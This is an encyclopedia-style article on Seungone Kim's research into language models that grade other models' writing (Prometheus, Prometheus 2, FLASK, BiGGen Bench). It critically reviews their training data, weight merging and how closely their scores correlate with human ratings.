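# Seungone Kim's research on language models as judges and on aligning models to individual preferences

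## Kim's career and the practice of grading models with models

Seungone Kim is a natural language processing researcher and doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) who studies how to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kim's best-known work is Prometheus, a family of freely downloadable models that Kim and coauthors trained to grade other models' writing against a written rubric. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper from outside the group, still cites Prometheus as an example of this approach. Kim also led BiGGen Bench, a test of language models that won a best paper award in 2025 at NAACL, one of the field's main conferences, and co-wrote papers such as Janus on fitting a model to individual users' preferences.

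Kim studied computer science at Yonsei University in Seoul from 2018 to early 2023, took a master's degree under Minjoon Seo at KAIST, a South Korean research university, from 2023 to 2024, and started a doctorate under Graham Neubig and Sean Welleck in autumn 2024. Kim's internships correspond closely to the papers. By Kim's own list, Kim worked on models specialized for single tasks in a KAIST lab in 2022, on the first Prometheus work at NAVER AI Lab, part of the Korean internet company NAVER, in 2023, and on benchmarks at LG AI Research in early 2024. Kim then worked on training data for reasoning at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, from May to December 2025, and lists a second stay there from May to December 2026.

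Nearly all of this is joint work. By June 2026, Kim's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, listed 41 papers, and Kim is a middle author on many of them. Kim's stated focus has also shifted slightly, from establishing "a science of language model behaviors" in 2024 to evaluation and "AI for Science" on the 2026 homepage.

### Why free-form text is hard to grade

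Unlike a multiple-choice test, most of what people ask of a chatbot has no answer key. For example, a model asked to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue might respond, "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air scatters the blue part most, so blue comes at you from every direction." That is a decent answer, and the problem is how to get a computer to score it as one.

The older method compares the response with an answer that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarization, count the words or runs of words that the two texts share. For example, the human answer might be "Light from the sun has every colour of the rainbow in it. Tiny bits of air bounce the blue around more than the rest, so wherever you look up you see blue." This gives the same explanation as the response, but the two share only one pair of neighbouring words,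 "the blue", so a metric that counts word pairs scores the response near zero. A copy of the human answer that said "bounce the red around" instead would be wrong, but it would match the original in 31 of 32 words.

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) identifies the main defect of such metrics as their failure to credit good answers that are worded differently. People can recognize these answers, but human evaluation is "exceptionally slow and costly" (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). A developer comparing many versions of a model can't wait for a panel to grade each one.

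### LLM-as-a-judge

Zheng and colleagues gave the name LLM-as-a-judge to the practice of having one large language model (LLM) grade another's output. The grading model is called the evaluator model, whether it was trained to grade or only given instructions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

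Grading takes two main forms. In direct assessment, the evaluator model scores a single response, here from 1 to 5. The sky answer might get a 4. In pairwise ranking, the evaluator model picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. For example, it might compare the sky answer with "Rayleigh scattering varies with the inverse fourth power of wavelength, so short wavelengths dominate." The sky answer is clearly better for a seven-year-old, but the second response is more precise about the physics.

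A score rubric defines what "better" means by stating a criterion and describing what earns each score. For the sky answer, the criterion could be "Could a seven-year-old follow this?", with a 1 for an explanation full of adult vocabulary, a 4 for one that is plain except for a single hard word, and a 5 for one that a child could fully understand. The sky answer would get a 4 because it uses the word "scatters", but it might well earn a 5 under a rubric about factual accuracy.

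The evaluator model can also receive a reference answer, an example of a response that would get the top score. In the running example, this is the human text about the rainbow. Unlike BLEU, the evaluator model can use the reference answer as a guide to content and ignore its wording. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) explains that the evaluator model then no longer has to solve the task itself before grading. Zheng and colleagues had already found a large effect in mathematics, where GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials with the default instructions and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

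*Prometheus 2* writes the two forms as functions. Direct assessment is

$$(i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $r$ the response, $a$ the reference answer, $e$ the rubric, $v$ a written piece of feedback and $s$ the score. Pairwise ranking is

$$(i, r_m, r_n, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

and here $e$ shrinks to the criterion alone, since there are no scores to describe. In both, the feedback comes before the verdict.

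Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 comparisons per question, instead of ten separate grades. But Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes. Pairwise choices can also be biased toward one position. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

### What a correlation measures

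To find out whether an evaluator model is any good, researchers usually collect human scores for the same responses and compute the Pearson correlation. This is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For human scores $x_k$ and judge scores $y_k$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(y_k - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}}$$

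Suppose people score four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both sets of scores lie -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from their own average. The numerator and denominator are both 5, so the correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every response one point higher than people do. If the judge gives 2, 3, 5 and 4, putting the last two responses in the wrong order, the correlation drops to 0.8. A judge that uses a narrower range of scores, giving 3, 3, 4 and 4, still reaches 0.89.

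A high correlation means that the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, but the judge could still give a 4 where people would give a 3. A constant offset like this is harmless when comparing two models' writing on the same test, but it is a problem for a rule such as "release nothing that scores below 4", and a correlation can't reveal it.

### Three early projects

*FLASK*, from mid-2023, combined most of these pieces before Prometheus existed. To replace the single grade for overall helpfulness, Ye and colleagues (2023), with Seungone Kim as fifth author, defined 12 skills, among them logical correctness, factuality, completeness, readability and harmlessness, and wrote a rubric for each. For each of 1,740 test items, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most, then graded the response from 1 to 5 on each. The sky answer might get a 5 for factuality and a 4 for readability,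 a difference that one overall grade would hide.

Ten people graded four models on 200 of the items as a check. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each automatic method with the human scores.

| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.289 |
| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.673 |
| GPT-4, FLASK | 0.732 |
| FLASK without the score rubric | 0.696 |
| FLASK without written reasoning before the score | 0.683 |
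| FLASK without the reference answer | 0.566 |

Most of the gain comes from the reference answer. Grading skill by skill adds less, and part of that gain comes from how Ye and colleagues set up the comparison. They copied the one overall score to every skill, so the single-score method could not show that a response was strong on facts but hard to read. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as evaluator, the Pearson correlation did not improve (0.450 with one overall score, 0.449 with FLASK), though the rank correlation did. Finer rubrics did make the grades more stable when the researchers padded a response with extra words. Prometheus later adopted the rubrics and reference answers and let users write their own criteria.

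The row about written reasoning connects to a project that Kim led jointly with Se June Joo. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and in early 2023 it helped very large models far more than small ones. In *The CoT Collection*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) suspected that small models lacked training examples, since only nine public datasets with written reasoning were in common use for training. They had OpenAI's Codex model write 1.84 million rationales over 1,060 tasks. Three of the authors wrote a handful of demonstrations for each of 26 families of tasks. Codex saw the correct answer before writing each rationale, so it only had to justify that answer. The team then trained Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on these rationales.

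On BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, the main reported gains are 4.34 points for the model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 2.60 points for the one with 11 billion. The first figure is for answers with reasoning, where the smaller model rose from 34.06% to 38.40%. The second is an average over answers with and without reasoning; with reasoning alone, the larger model's gain in the results table is 3.63 points. The original small model scored 37.14% when it answered without reasoning first, so the trained model's best score was only 1.26 points higher than the original's best. The trained large model did slightly better without reasoning (42.56%) than with it (42.20%), so at that size the benefit did not depend on writing out the steps.

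The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Training on 10,000 examples spread across all 1,060 tasks worked better than training on 180,000 examples from nine tasks. Models designed to reason at length have since made those results outdated, but Kim, Shin and colleagues carried the approach into Prometheus, which they trained to write feedback before giving a score. Concern about reproducibility also influenced Prometheus. After OpenAI shut down Codex, Kim and colleagues called such withdrawals "extremely concerning" for anyone who wants to reproduce a result.

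The third strand is about combining models. In 2022 the usual way to make a model handle unfamiliar tasks was to train it on as many tasks as possible, each phrased as an instruction. In *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023), Jang, Seungone Kim (the second author) and colleagues instead trained 296 separate experts, each a small add-on to the same 3-billion-parameter model and each trained on a single task. The best expert, trained only on a commonsense reading test, averaged 54.63% on 11 unfamiliar datasets, compared with 51.43% for T0-3B, a model of the same size trained on the whole range of tasks.

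Only 7 of the 296 experts beat T0-3B, and the researchers picked the best one by its scores on those same 11 datasets. On 13 other datasets, its lead shrank to 1.29 points. When a search program chose the expert for each task, the method led T0-3B by 2.05 points on the original 11 datasets but trailed it by 5.37 points on eight tasks that require written text. The experiment shows that the choice of training task can matter more than the number of tasks, but it doesn't provide a dependable way to choose.

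Jang and colleagues also merged experts, and this is the part that lasted. Weight merging combines the parameters of separately trained models into one model. If $\theta_{pre}$ stands for the parameters of the common starting model and $\theta_i$ for those of expert $i$, the merged model is

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{pre} + \sum_i \lambda_i (\theta_i - \theta_{pre})$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each expert goes in. They merged an expert in English summarization with an expert in translation and asked for a summary in another language. The merged models averaged 12.43 on ROUGE-L against 9.71 for a model trained on many tasks at once. They won in four languages, with the largest gains in Korean and Japanese, and lost badly in Chinese. The scores are low throughout, and ROUGE is the kind of metric described above, so this is a proof of concept. Kim came back to merging twice, in Prometheus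 2 to unite the two forms of grading and in Personalized Soups to combine preferences.

### Other work

Kim's first paper, *Mind the Gap!* (Kim, Joo, Chae and colleagues, 2022), improved summaries of conversations by supplying commonsense inferences about what the speakers leave unsaid. Three 2024 papers with other lead authors concern reasoning. *LangBridge* (Yoon, Jang and colleagues, 2024) joined a multilingual model to one that reasons well, using training data only in English. Think-and-Execute (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has a model write pseudocode for a whole class of problems and then trace through it for each case. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had models find the first wrong step in their own mathematical solutions and used that signal to train them. Kim has also worked on tests in Korean. KMMLU (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 35,030 multiple-choice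 questions from original Korean exams, on which models at the time struggled to pass 60%. By July 2026, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a newer Korean model, used a 2025 test called KMMLU-Pro instead. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), with Kim as last author, tests web research. On 300 problems that native speakers wrote and checked, leading models including GPT-5.5 solved between 30.00% and 45.67%, and models from South Korea's national programme solved at most 10.33%.

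AgoraBench, which Kim led, measures how well a model makes training data for other models. In *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had six models generate 1.26 million examples and trained 99 student models on them. They measured how much of the gap each student closed between the raw Llama-3.1-8B model and the version Meta had finished for release. GPT-4o did best at both solving problems and making data, but the two rankings differed among the other models. The largest Llama model averaged 75.0 on problem-solving tests and its students closed 11.3% of the gap, while the smallest averaged 50.2 and its students closed 15.9%. Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict skill at making training data, though with six generators and a single base model for the students, the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

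## Prometheus: open models trained to grade by a written rubric

By late 2023, GPT-4 was the usual evaluator model for free-form text. Kim and colleagues gave three reasons to look for an alternative. OpenAI controlled GPT-4 and did not disclose how it worked, though researchers needed a neutral evaluator. OpenAI could also change the model at any time, which made results hard to reproduce. Finally, grading was expensive. In their example, grading 1,000 responses from each of 16 models could cost over $2,000. Developers might also prefer not to send an unreleased model's outputs to OpenAI.

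The open models of the time were poor substitutes. Llama-2-Chat 70B was Meta's largest open chat model, but the scores it gave to responses on MT Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts, had a correlation of only 0.226 with GPT-4's. The Llama models also often failed to state a score in a form a program could read. Kim and his co-first authors, Jamin Shin and Yejin Cho, therefore led an effort to train an open model specifically for grading.

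### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Training such a model requires examples of good, middling and bad responses, graded on many different criteria. The team had GPT-4 write these examples and named the dataset the Feedback Collection.

The authors first wrote 50 score rubrics by hand. They then prompted GPT-4 with four rubrics at a time to generate a new one and paraphrase it, and after ten rounds there were 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which the criterion would apply, since a rubric such as "Is it formal enough to send to my boss" is useless for a maths problem. This gave 20,000 instructions, each with a reference answer. Finally, GPT-4 wrote five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded responses, 20,000 at each score.

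The prompt specified the same number of sentences for responses at every score. Without that rule, the better responses would probably have been longer, and a model trained on them could have learned to reward length.

GPT-4 received a score and wrote each of these responses to match it, so the label is the intended score, not a grade GPT-4 gave after reading the response. When the researchers later asked GPT-4 to grade test responses made in the same way, its grades correlated with the intended scores at only 0.742.

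The team created Prometheus by training the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat on this data. Prometheus writes its feedback first, then a fixed marker and the score.

### How closely Prometheus matched people

Prometheus's best-known result is a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The researchers measured this on 45 items, each with its own rubric, and left out all code and maths questions. With so few items, a 95% interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the lead over GPT-4 could be due to chance. Prometheus did much worse on larger tests.

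| Test | Scores compared with | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 items, no code or maths | People | 0.897 | 0.882 |
| FLASK | People | 0.449 | 0.679 |
| MT Bench | GPT-4 | 0.473 | 0.952 (with itself) |
| Vicuna Bench (80 chat prompts) | GPT-4 | 0.466 | 0.925 (with itself) |

The FLASK row comes from the Prometheus 2 paper, which also reports a correlation of 0.404 between Prometheus and a later version of GPT-4 on MT Bench. GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.450, so Prometheus had no advantage there over a model it had easily beaten on the 45 items. One likely reason is that some of the 45 items came from a test set built like the Feedback Collection. Responses written to deserve a 1 or a 5 are easier to tell apart than the ordinary output of the four chatbots in FLASK.

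Leaving out code also affected Prometheus's grading. In one example from the first paper, a C++ program is supposed to count how often a given word appears in a file, but it overwrites that word with each new word it reads, so it counts every word. GPT-4 spotted the error and gave the program 3 out of 5. Prometheus gave it a 5, calling it correct and efficient.

Prometheus did better on feedback quality than its scores would suggest. Human annotators preferred its feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being vague and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh.

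Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B model several times, leaving out one component each time to see which ones mattered. The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with GPT-4's. The first two columns are for the team's own test set, with rubrics the model had seen in training and rubrics it had not, respectively.

| Training of the 7B model | Seen rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
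|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No score rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The reference answer matters most, as it did in FLASK. Prometheus is therefore less independent than it looks, because someone has to supply a top-scoring answer to every question. For MT Bench and Vicuna Bench, the team got those answers from GPT-4.

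### Prometheus 2: two graders merged into one

The first Prometheus could only do direct assessment, so to choose between two responses it had to grade each one separately. The researchers repeated the grading until the scores differed. Kim and Juyoung Suk, the joint first authors, and their colleagues set out to build a model that could also do pairwise ranking.

The team built the Preference Collection, a set of 200,000 comparisons, from responses it had already graded. Each of the 20,000 instructions had five graded responses, which form $\binom{5}{2} = 10$ different pairs, and the response with the higher score in each pair is the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback for each pair on what the two responses had in common and where they differed. Annotators checked 200 examples and found the feedback consistent with the verdict in 99.5% of them.

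The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. The team instead trained two copies of the same model, one on each dataset, and merged their weights. In the simplest version, every parameter of the new model is a weighted average:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ holds the parameters of the direct assessment model, $\theta_p$ those of the pairwise model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

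The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which works on the changes that training made. Let $\theta_{init}$ be the common starting model and $\delta_d = \theta_d - \theta_{init}$ the change from direct assessment training. DARE sets a random share $p$ of the entries in $\delta_d$ to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$, which keeps the expected total change the same. If $p$ is 0.5, for example, a change of 0.02 becomes either 0 or 0.04. It does the same to the pairwise changes $\delta_p$ and adds both thinned-out sets back to the starting model:

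$$\theta = \theta_{init} + \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\delta}_p$$

DARE-Linear drops some of the changes on the idea that many are redundant. If it drops none, it is the same as the linear formula. The choice of variant made little difference. For the 7B model, DARE-Linear averaged 0.660 on direct assessment and 78.44% on pairwise ranking, while plain linear merging averaged 0.652 and 78.06%.

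The starting models were Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, both from Mistral. For the larger model, merging beat every alternative. The table gives averages over three tests of each kind.

| Training of the 8x7B model | Direct assessment: correlation with GPT-4 | Pairwise ranking: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None, only prompted | 0.541 | 74.56% |
| Direct assessment data only | 0.625 | 64.40% |
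| Pairwise data only | not tested | 75.36% |
| Both datasets together | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Two models, merged | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Training on both datasets together gave lower correlations than training on direct assessment alone, so the two tasks seem to have interfered with each other.

Merging any two models might help by averaging out their errors, so the team tested this with the 7B model. Merging two direct assessment models trained with different random seeds gave 0.517, slightly worse than a single model (0.539). Two merged pairwise models also did slightly worse than one (72.21% against 72.61%). The benefit therefore came from combining different formats. Kim and colleagues can't fully explain why. Their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough for merging to work, but different enough to interfere with each other in joint training.

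The pairwise evidence is weak for the smaller, 7B model. In a single run, merging beat joint training by only 0.44 percentage points, and it lost by more than five points on one of the three tests. The model's direct assessment figures are also inconsistent. Its FLASK correlation with GPT-4 is 0.617 in the main results but 0.659 in the comparison of training methods, which is exactly the figure for the 8x7B model. This looks like a copying error, although the untrained models' FLASK figures also differ between the two tables. Using 0.617 lowers the merged model's average from 0.624 to 0.610, still far above the 0.485 for joint training.

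On FLASK, the 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, up from 0.449 for the first Prometheus and about halfway to GPT-4's 0.679. Some of this improvement came from the newer starting model. Before being trained to grade, Mixtral scored 0.420 and Llama-2-Chat 13B only 0.263. Prometheus 2 still relied heavily on reference answers. Without them, its correlation fell to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell only to 0.616.

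### What outside tests found

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested the first Prometheus and three other trained judges two months before Prometheus 2 appeared. Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test set, with a correlation of 0.864 to GPT-4's 0.742. But on one test that required choosing between two responses, it was right only 24.58% of the time, or 54.24% when it graded the two separately, while GPT-4 was right 84.24% of the time. The poor result is unsurprising because Prometheus was never trained to compare responses, which Prometheus 2 was built to do.

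Two other findings are harder to dismiss. One test pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better. Across four such sets, the 7B Prometheus picked the correct answer in 17.4% to 32.6% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 picked it in 64.2% to 76.6%. Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth the size of a 7B model, as a simple classifier on the Feedback Collection. It can't write feedback, but it reached 0.835 on the Prometheus test set. A high score on that set therefore seems to depend more on learning how GPT-4 writes answers meant to earn a 2 or a 4 than on understanding quality.

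They also questioned whether Prometheus used its rubrics at all. A prompt written specifically for detecting toxic text gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for the standard prompt. The retraining experiments suggest that the model did use them, since removing rubrics lowered the correlation on new rubrics from 0.847 to 0.745. Rubrics probably affect its grading on material like its training data, and much less on other material.

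Prometheus 2 did poorly in a more recent test. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared judges on 534 items in eight tasks, such as spotting text that could harm a brand. On every task except spotting personal information, the 7B Prometheus 2 did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model from Alibaba with no special training as a judge. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that specialized models are unsuitable as general-purpose judges.

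That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The other four specialized models were safety filters, which were not designed to follow custom criteria. The test also required yes-or-no verdicts, and the researchers suggest that this format or the lack of reference answers may have hurt Prometheus 2's performance. Still, real users will often want a yes-or-no verdict and have no reference answer.

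Kim and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2024. Prometheus 2 can give a score from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses, but it can't reliably grade out of 10, rank five responses at once or work through a checklist. They wrote that open models grade badly unless they are trained for it, and that this training makes them less flexible, while proprietary models can follow almost any well-described format. They also wrote that it is crucial to use human evaluation alongside such models.

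### Whether general open models now do the job better

The 2023 Prometheus paper argued for a judge that researchers could inspect, keep fixed and run cheaply. This required a specially trained model only because general open models graded so badly at the time, and they no longer do.

For ordinary grading in English, a newer starting model helped more than Prometheus training. The clearest evidence comes from *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which Kim co-wrote. It tested judges on RewardBench, a standard set of English response pairs. Qwen2.5 7B, with no training in grading, chose correctly 78.2% of the time, ahead of both the 7B (72.1%) and 8x7B (74.1%) versions of Prometheus 2. When the team trained several starting models on the same kind of grading data, Mistral-7B reached 70.8% and Qwen2.5 7B reached 77.7%, no better than Qwen had done without the training.

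Training helped much more in other uses. When a judge had to pick the best of 30 candidate responses, Prometheus 2 7B's picks beat the original output 62.6% of the time, compared with 55.9% for untrained Qwen2.5 7B's picks. A specialized judge can also outperform general ones in a narrow field. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, reports that a trained 9B judge beat every general open-weight judge and matched the average closed one.

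Recent open-weight general models have largely closed the gap with proprietary ones. On the English part of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests judges on separate criteria, the open-weight Qwen3-32B scored 41.5, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.5) and GPT-5 (39.9). The measure is macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones and has a maximum of 100. These scores are low, and a judge that always gave the most common verdict would have been right more often than any of those tested. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied how judges grade plans for using software tools in *AgentJudgeBench*. When they compared the judges with people, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight general model from OpenAI, came closest.

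They also found that reference answers do not always help. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points less accurate when shown the correct solution, perhaps because they followed it too closely. Detailed rubrics improved accuracy by up to 6.5 points in one setup, but in another they helped less overall and lowered accuracy on hard questions.

Rubrics have a further limit when they list several criteria. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often agree on which response is clearer or more detailed but disagree on how much each quality should count. Naming the qualities in a rubric did not directly control those weights. Prometheus mostly avoids this problem by grading one criterion at a time, and a general model can do the same.

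So for most users a strong general open-weight model now meets the original need better. Users can keep it on a fixed version and choose whatever format the task requires. Prometheus 2 still has the advantage that its team also released the training data, and it is smaller than the largest of these models. But a fixed version guarantees only repeatable results. As *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out, stable scores from an open judge do not show that people would agree with them.

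### Images, other languages and a software library

*Prometheus-Vision*, a 2024 project led by Seongyun Lee with Kim as second author, extended rubric-based grading to models that take images as well as text. The evaluator is also a vision-language model, so it can process the image that a response describes.

M-Prometheus, which José Pombal led, covers languages besides English. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on English data and new examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. One of their tests was MM-Eval, a 2024 benchmark by Guijin Son, Kim and others that covers up to 18 languages, mostly in text from native speakers. It includes problems that translated tests tend to miss, such as a response that slips into a second language. The 14B model scored 77.3% on it, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o and 68.2% for the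 same Qwen model without this training. The gain was larger for literary translation, where the 7B model's rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.18 to 0.44.

The code for running and training these judges is in an open library called prometheus-eval. Pombal and colleagues, including Kim, used it to train M-Prometheus in 2025. Wider adoption looks limited, at least in multilingual research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges. Most used a GPT model, and one used Prometheus.

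## BiGGen Bench and the tests of whether a judge can be trusted

Users of Prometheus can write their own rubrics, but a test of many abilities needs many good ones. BiGGen Bench has a separate rubric for every item. In *The BiGGen Bench*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) argued that a general criterion such as helpfulness is too vague to reveal what a model can do. FLASK's 12 skills are more specific, but it uses the same rubric for every item that tests a given skill.

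In one maths item, the model must find $xyz$ for positive integers with $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 560$, without running code. The criterion is whether the reasoning substitutes the variables several times to reduce 560. This works because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. Since 560 is divisible by 4, all three numbers must be even. Substituting $x = 2a$, $y = 2b$ and $z = 2c$ gives $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 140$. Since 140 is also divisible by 4, repeating the step leaves 35. The only way to write 35 as a sum of three squares is 25 + 9 + 1, so the original numbers are 20, 12 and 4, and their product is 960.

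The evaluator model grades each response by direct assessment, using the same prompt format as Prometheus. A response that halves the variables twice and reaches 960 meets the criterion, so it should score higher than one that finds 20, 12 and 4 by trial and error, even though both answers are correct. A rubric this specific is useful for checking reasoning, but it can tie the score to its author's preferred method when trial and error is also a legitimate way to solve the problem.

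### How the team built the test

Eighteen coauthors and ten native speakers of languages other than English wrote the first items by hand. Kim dropped 23 tasks whose items were mostly confusing or too easy, which left 77 tasks with five items each, or 385 in total. The team then had GPT-4 write more items, using these as examples. For each new item, they generated five candidates and kept the least similar one. This doubled the set to 770.

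Two coauthors checked each item. The team revised an item if only one of them found a fault and dropped it if both did. They dropped five, leaving 765.

The tasks cover nine capabilities: following instructions, keeping to the given context (grounding), reasoning, planning, refining a draft, safety, theory of mind (working out what others think and feel), using tools, and working in languages besides English.

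### What the scores showed about 103 models

The team tested 28 base models (trained only to predict text), 61 chat models (trained further to follow instructions), and 14 proprietary models. Five evaluator models graded the responses: two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Prometheus 2 8x7B, and a version of Prometheus 2 that the team retrained for this benchmark. The main analysis uses the scores from GPT-4 Turbo.

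The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variance in average scores among base models but only 22% among chat models. Chat models of the same size differ in how their developers trained them after pretraining, and this seems to affect their scores a lot. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, for example, scored about as well on reasoning and refinement as the best open chat models with 70 to 141 billion parameters.

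Kim and colleagues also reported that chat models' lead over base models narrowed in instruction following but not in reasoning or tool use. Their statistics don't support such a sharp contrast. The lead shrank with model size in every capability they compared, and at nearly the same rate in instruction following (a coefficient of -0.09) as in tool use (-0.08) and reasoning (-0.07).

The contrast is clearer between open chat models and proprietary ones. In instruction following, proprietary models averaged 4.01 and open ones 3.57. The gap was wider in reasoning, at 3.93 to 3.09, and widest in languages other than English, at 3.16 to 2.08. These scores are all from mid-2024, so they can't show whether any of the gaps were closing.

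The leaderboard has not kept up with newer models. By June 2025, the files behind *BiGGen-Bench-Leaderboard* had not changed for about a year, although prometheus-eval, the team's Hugging Face account, still had the page online that November. The data remain in use elsewhere, and Stanford AIMS offers the released grades for 76,555 responses on its *BiGGen-Bench* page, part of a database for measurement research.

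### How closely the judges matched people

People graded about 3,200 responses. Fewer than 30 crowd workers graded four models' answers to each of 695 items, and the ten people who had written the 70 multilingual items graded six models' answers to each of those. The table shows each evaluator model's Pearson correlation with the human scores.

| Capability | Prometheus 2 8x7B | Prometheus 2, retrained | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) |
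|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.413 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.641 | 0.647 |
| Grounding | 0.526 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.718 |
| Reasoning | 0.517 | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.643 | 0.695 |
| Planning | 0.607 | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Refinement | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| Multilingual | 0.459 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.583 | 0.574 |
| Safety | 0.516 | 0.691 | 0.634 | 0.653 | 0.692 |
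| Theory of mind | 0.371 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.420 | 0.478 |
| Tool use | 0.412 | 0.441 | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.551 |
| Average | 0.471 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.623 |

A majority vote of all five reached 0.627, barely better than GPT-4 Turbo alone.

Kim and colleagues stressed that these correlations are statistically significant, but that only means they are unlikely to be zero. With 3,200 responses, any correlation above about 0.035 would pass the usual test. When the team checked for bias towards long responses, the correlation between length and score over 78,795 grades had a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-42}$, but it was only 0.05, and they rightly treated it as negligible.

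A correlation of 0.623 is much stronger than that, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. The judge's scores account for 39% of the variance in human scores, which is the square of the correlation. Using them to predict the human scores would give errors only about 22% smaller than guessing the average every time. For theory of mind, the reduction is about 12%. Lee (2025), one of the coauthors, called 0.623 a sign of "strong consistency with human judgment" in *BiGGen Bench*, a post for LG AI Research. That description is too generous for individual grades.

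The figures may also be too high because of how the team chose the crowd workers. Candidates qualified only if their scores on four trial items had a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's. About a quarter of the 102 candidates went on to grade. The test was meant to exclude careless graders, but it also excluded careful ones who disagreed with GPT-4.

The judges are more useful for comparing models, because averaging over hundreds of items cancels out much of the error. Across 42 models, the scores GPT-4 Turbo gave on BiGGen Bench had a correlation of 0.909 with LMSYS Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

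The item-specific rubrics gave higher correlations with human judgments than general criteria or FLASK's skill rubrics did, for both judges the team tested this way. The retrained Prometheus 2 with item-specific rubrics even did better than GPT-4 Turbo with general criteria. Surprisingly, FLASK's rubrics did worse than the general ones. Kim and colleagues suggested this was because FLASK started from the skills and matched them to suitable items, whereas BiGGen Bench started from the items.

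### Making the open judge better

One of the two ways the team tried to improve Prometheus 2 was to have it grade each response three times and take the majority score. This raised its average correlation with human scores from 0.471 to 0.502. Grading five times raised it only to 0.503.

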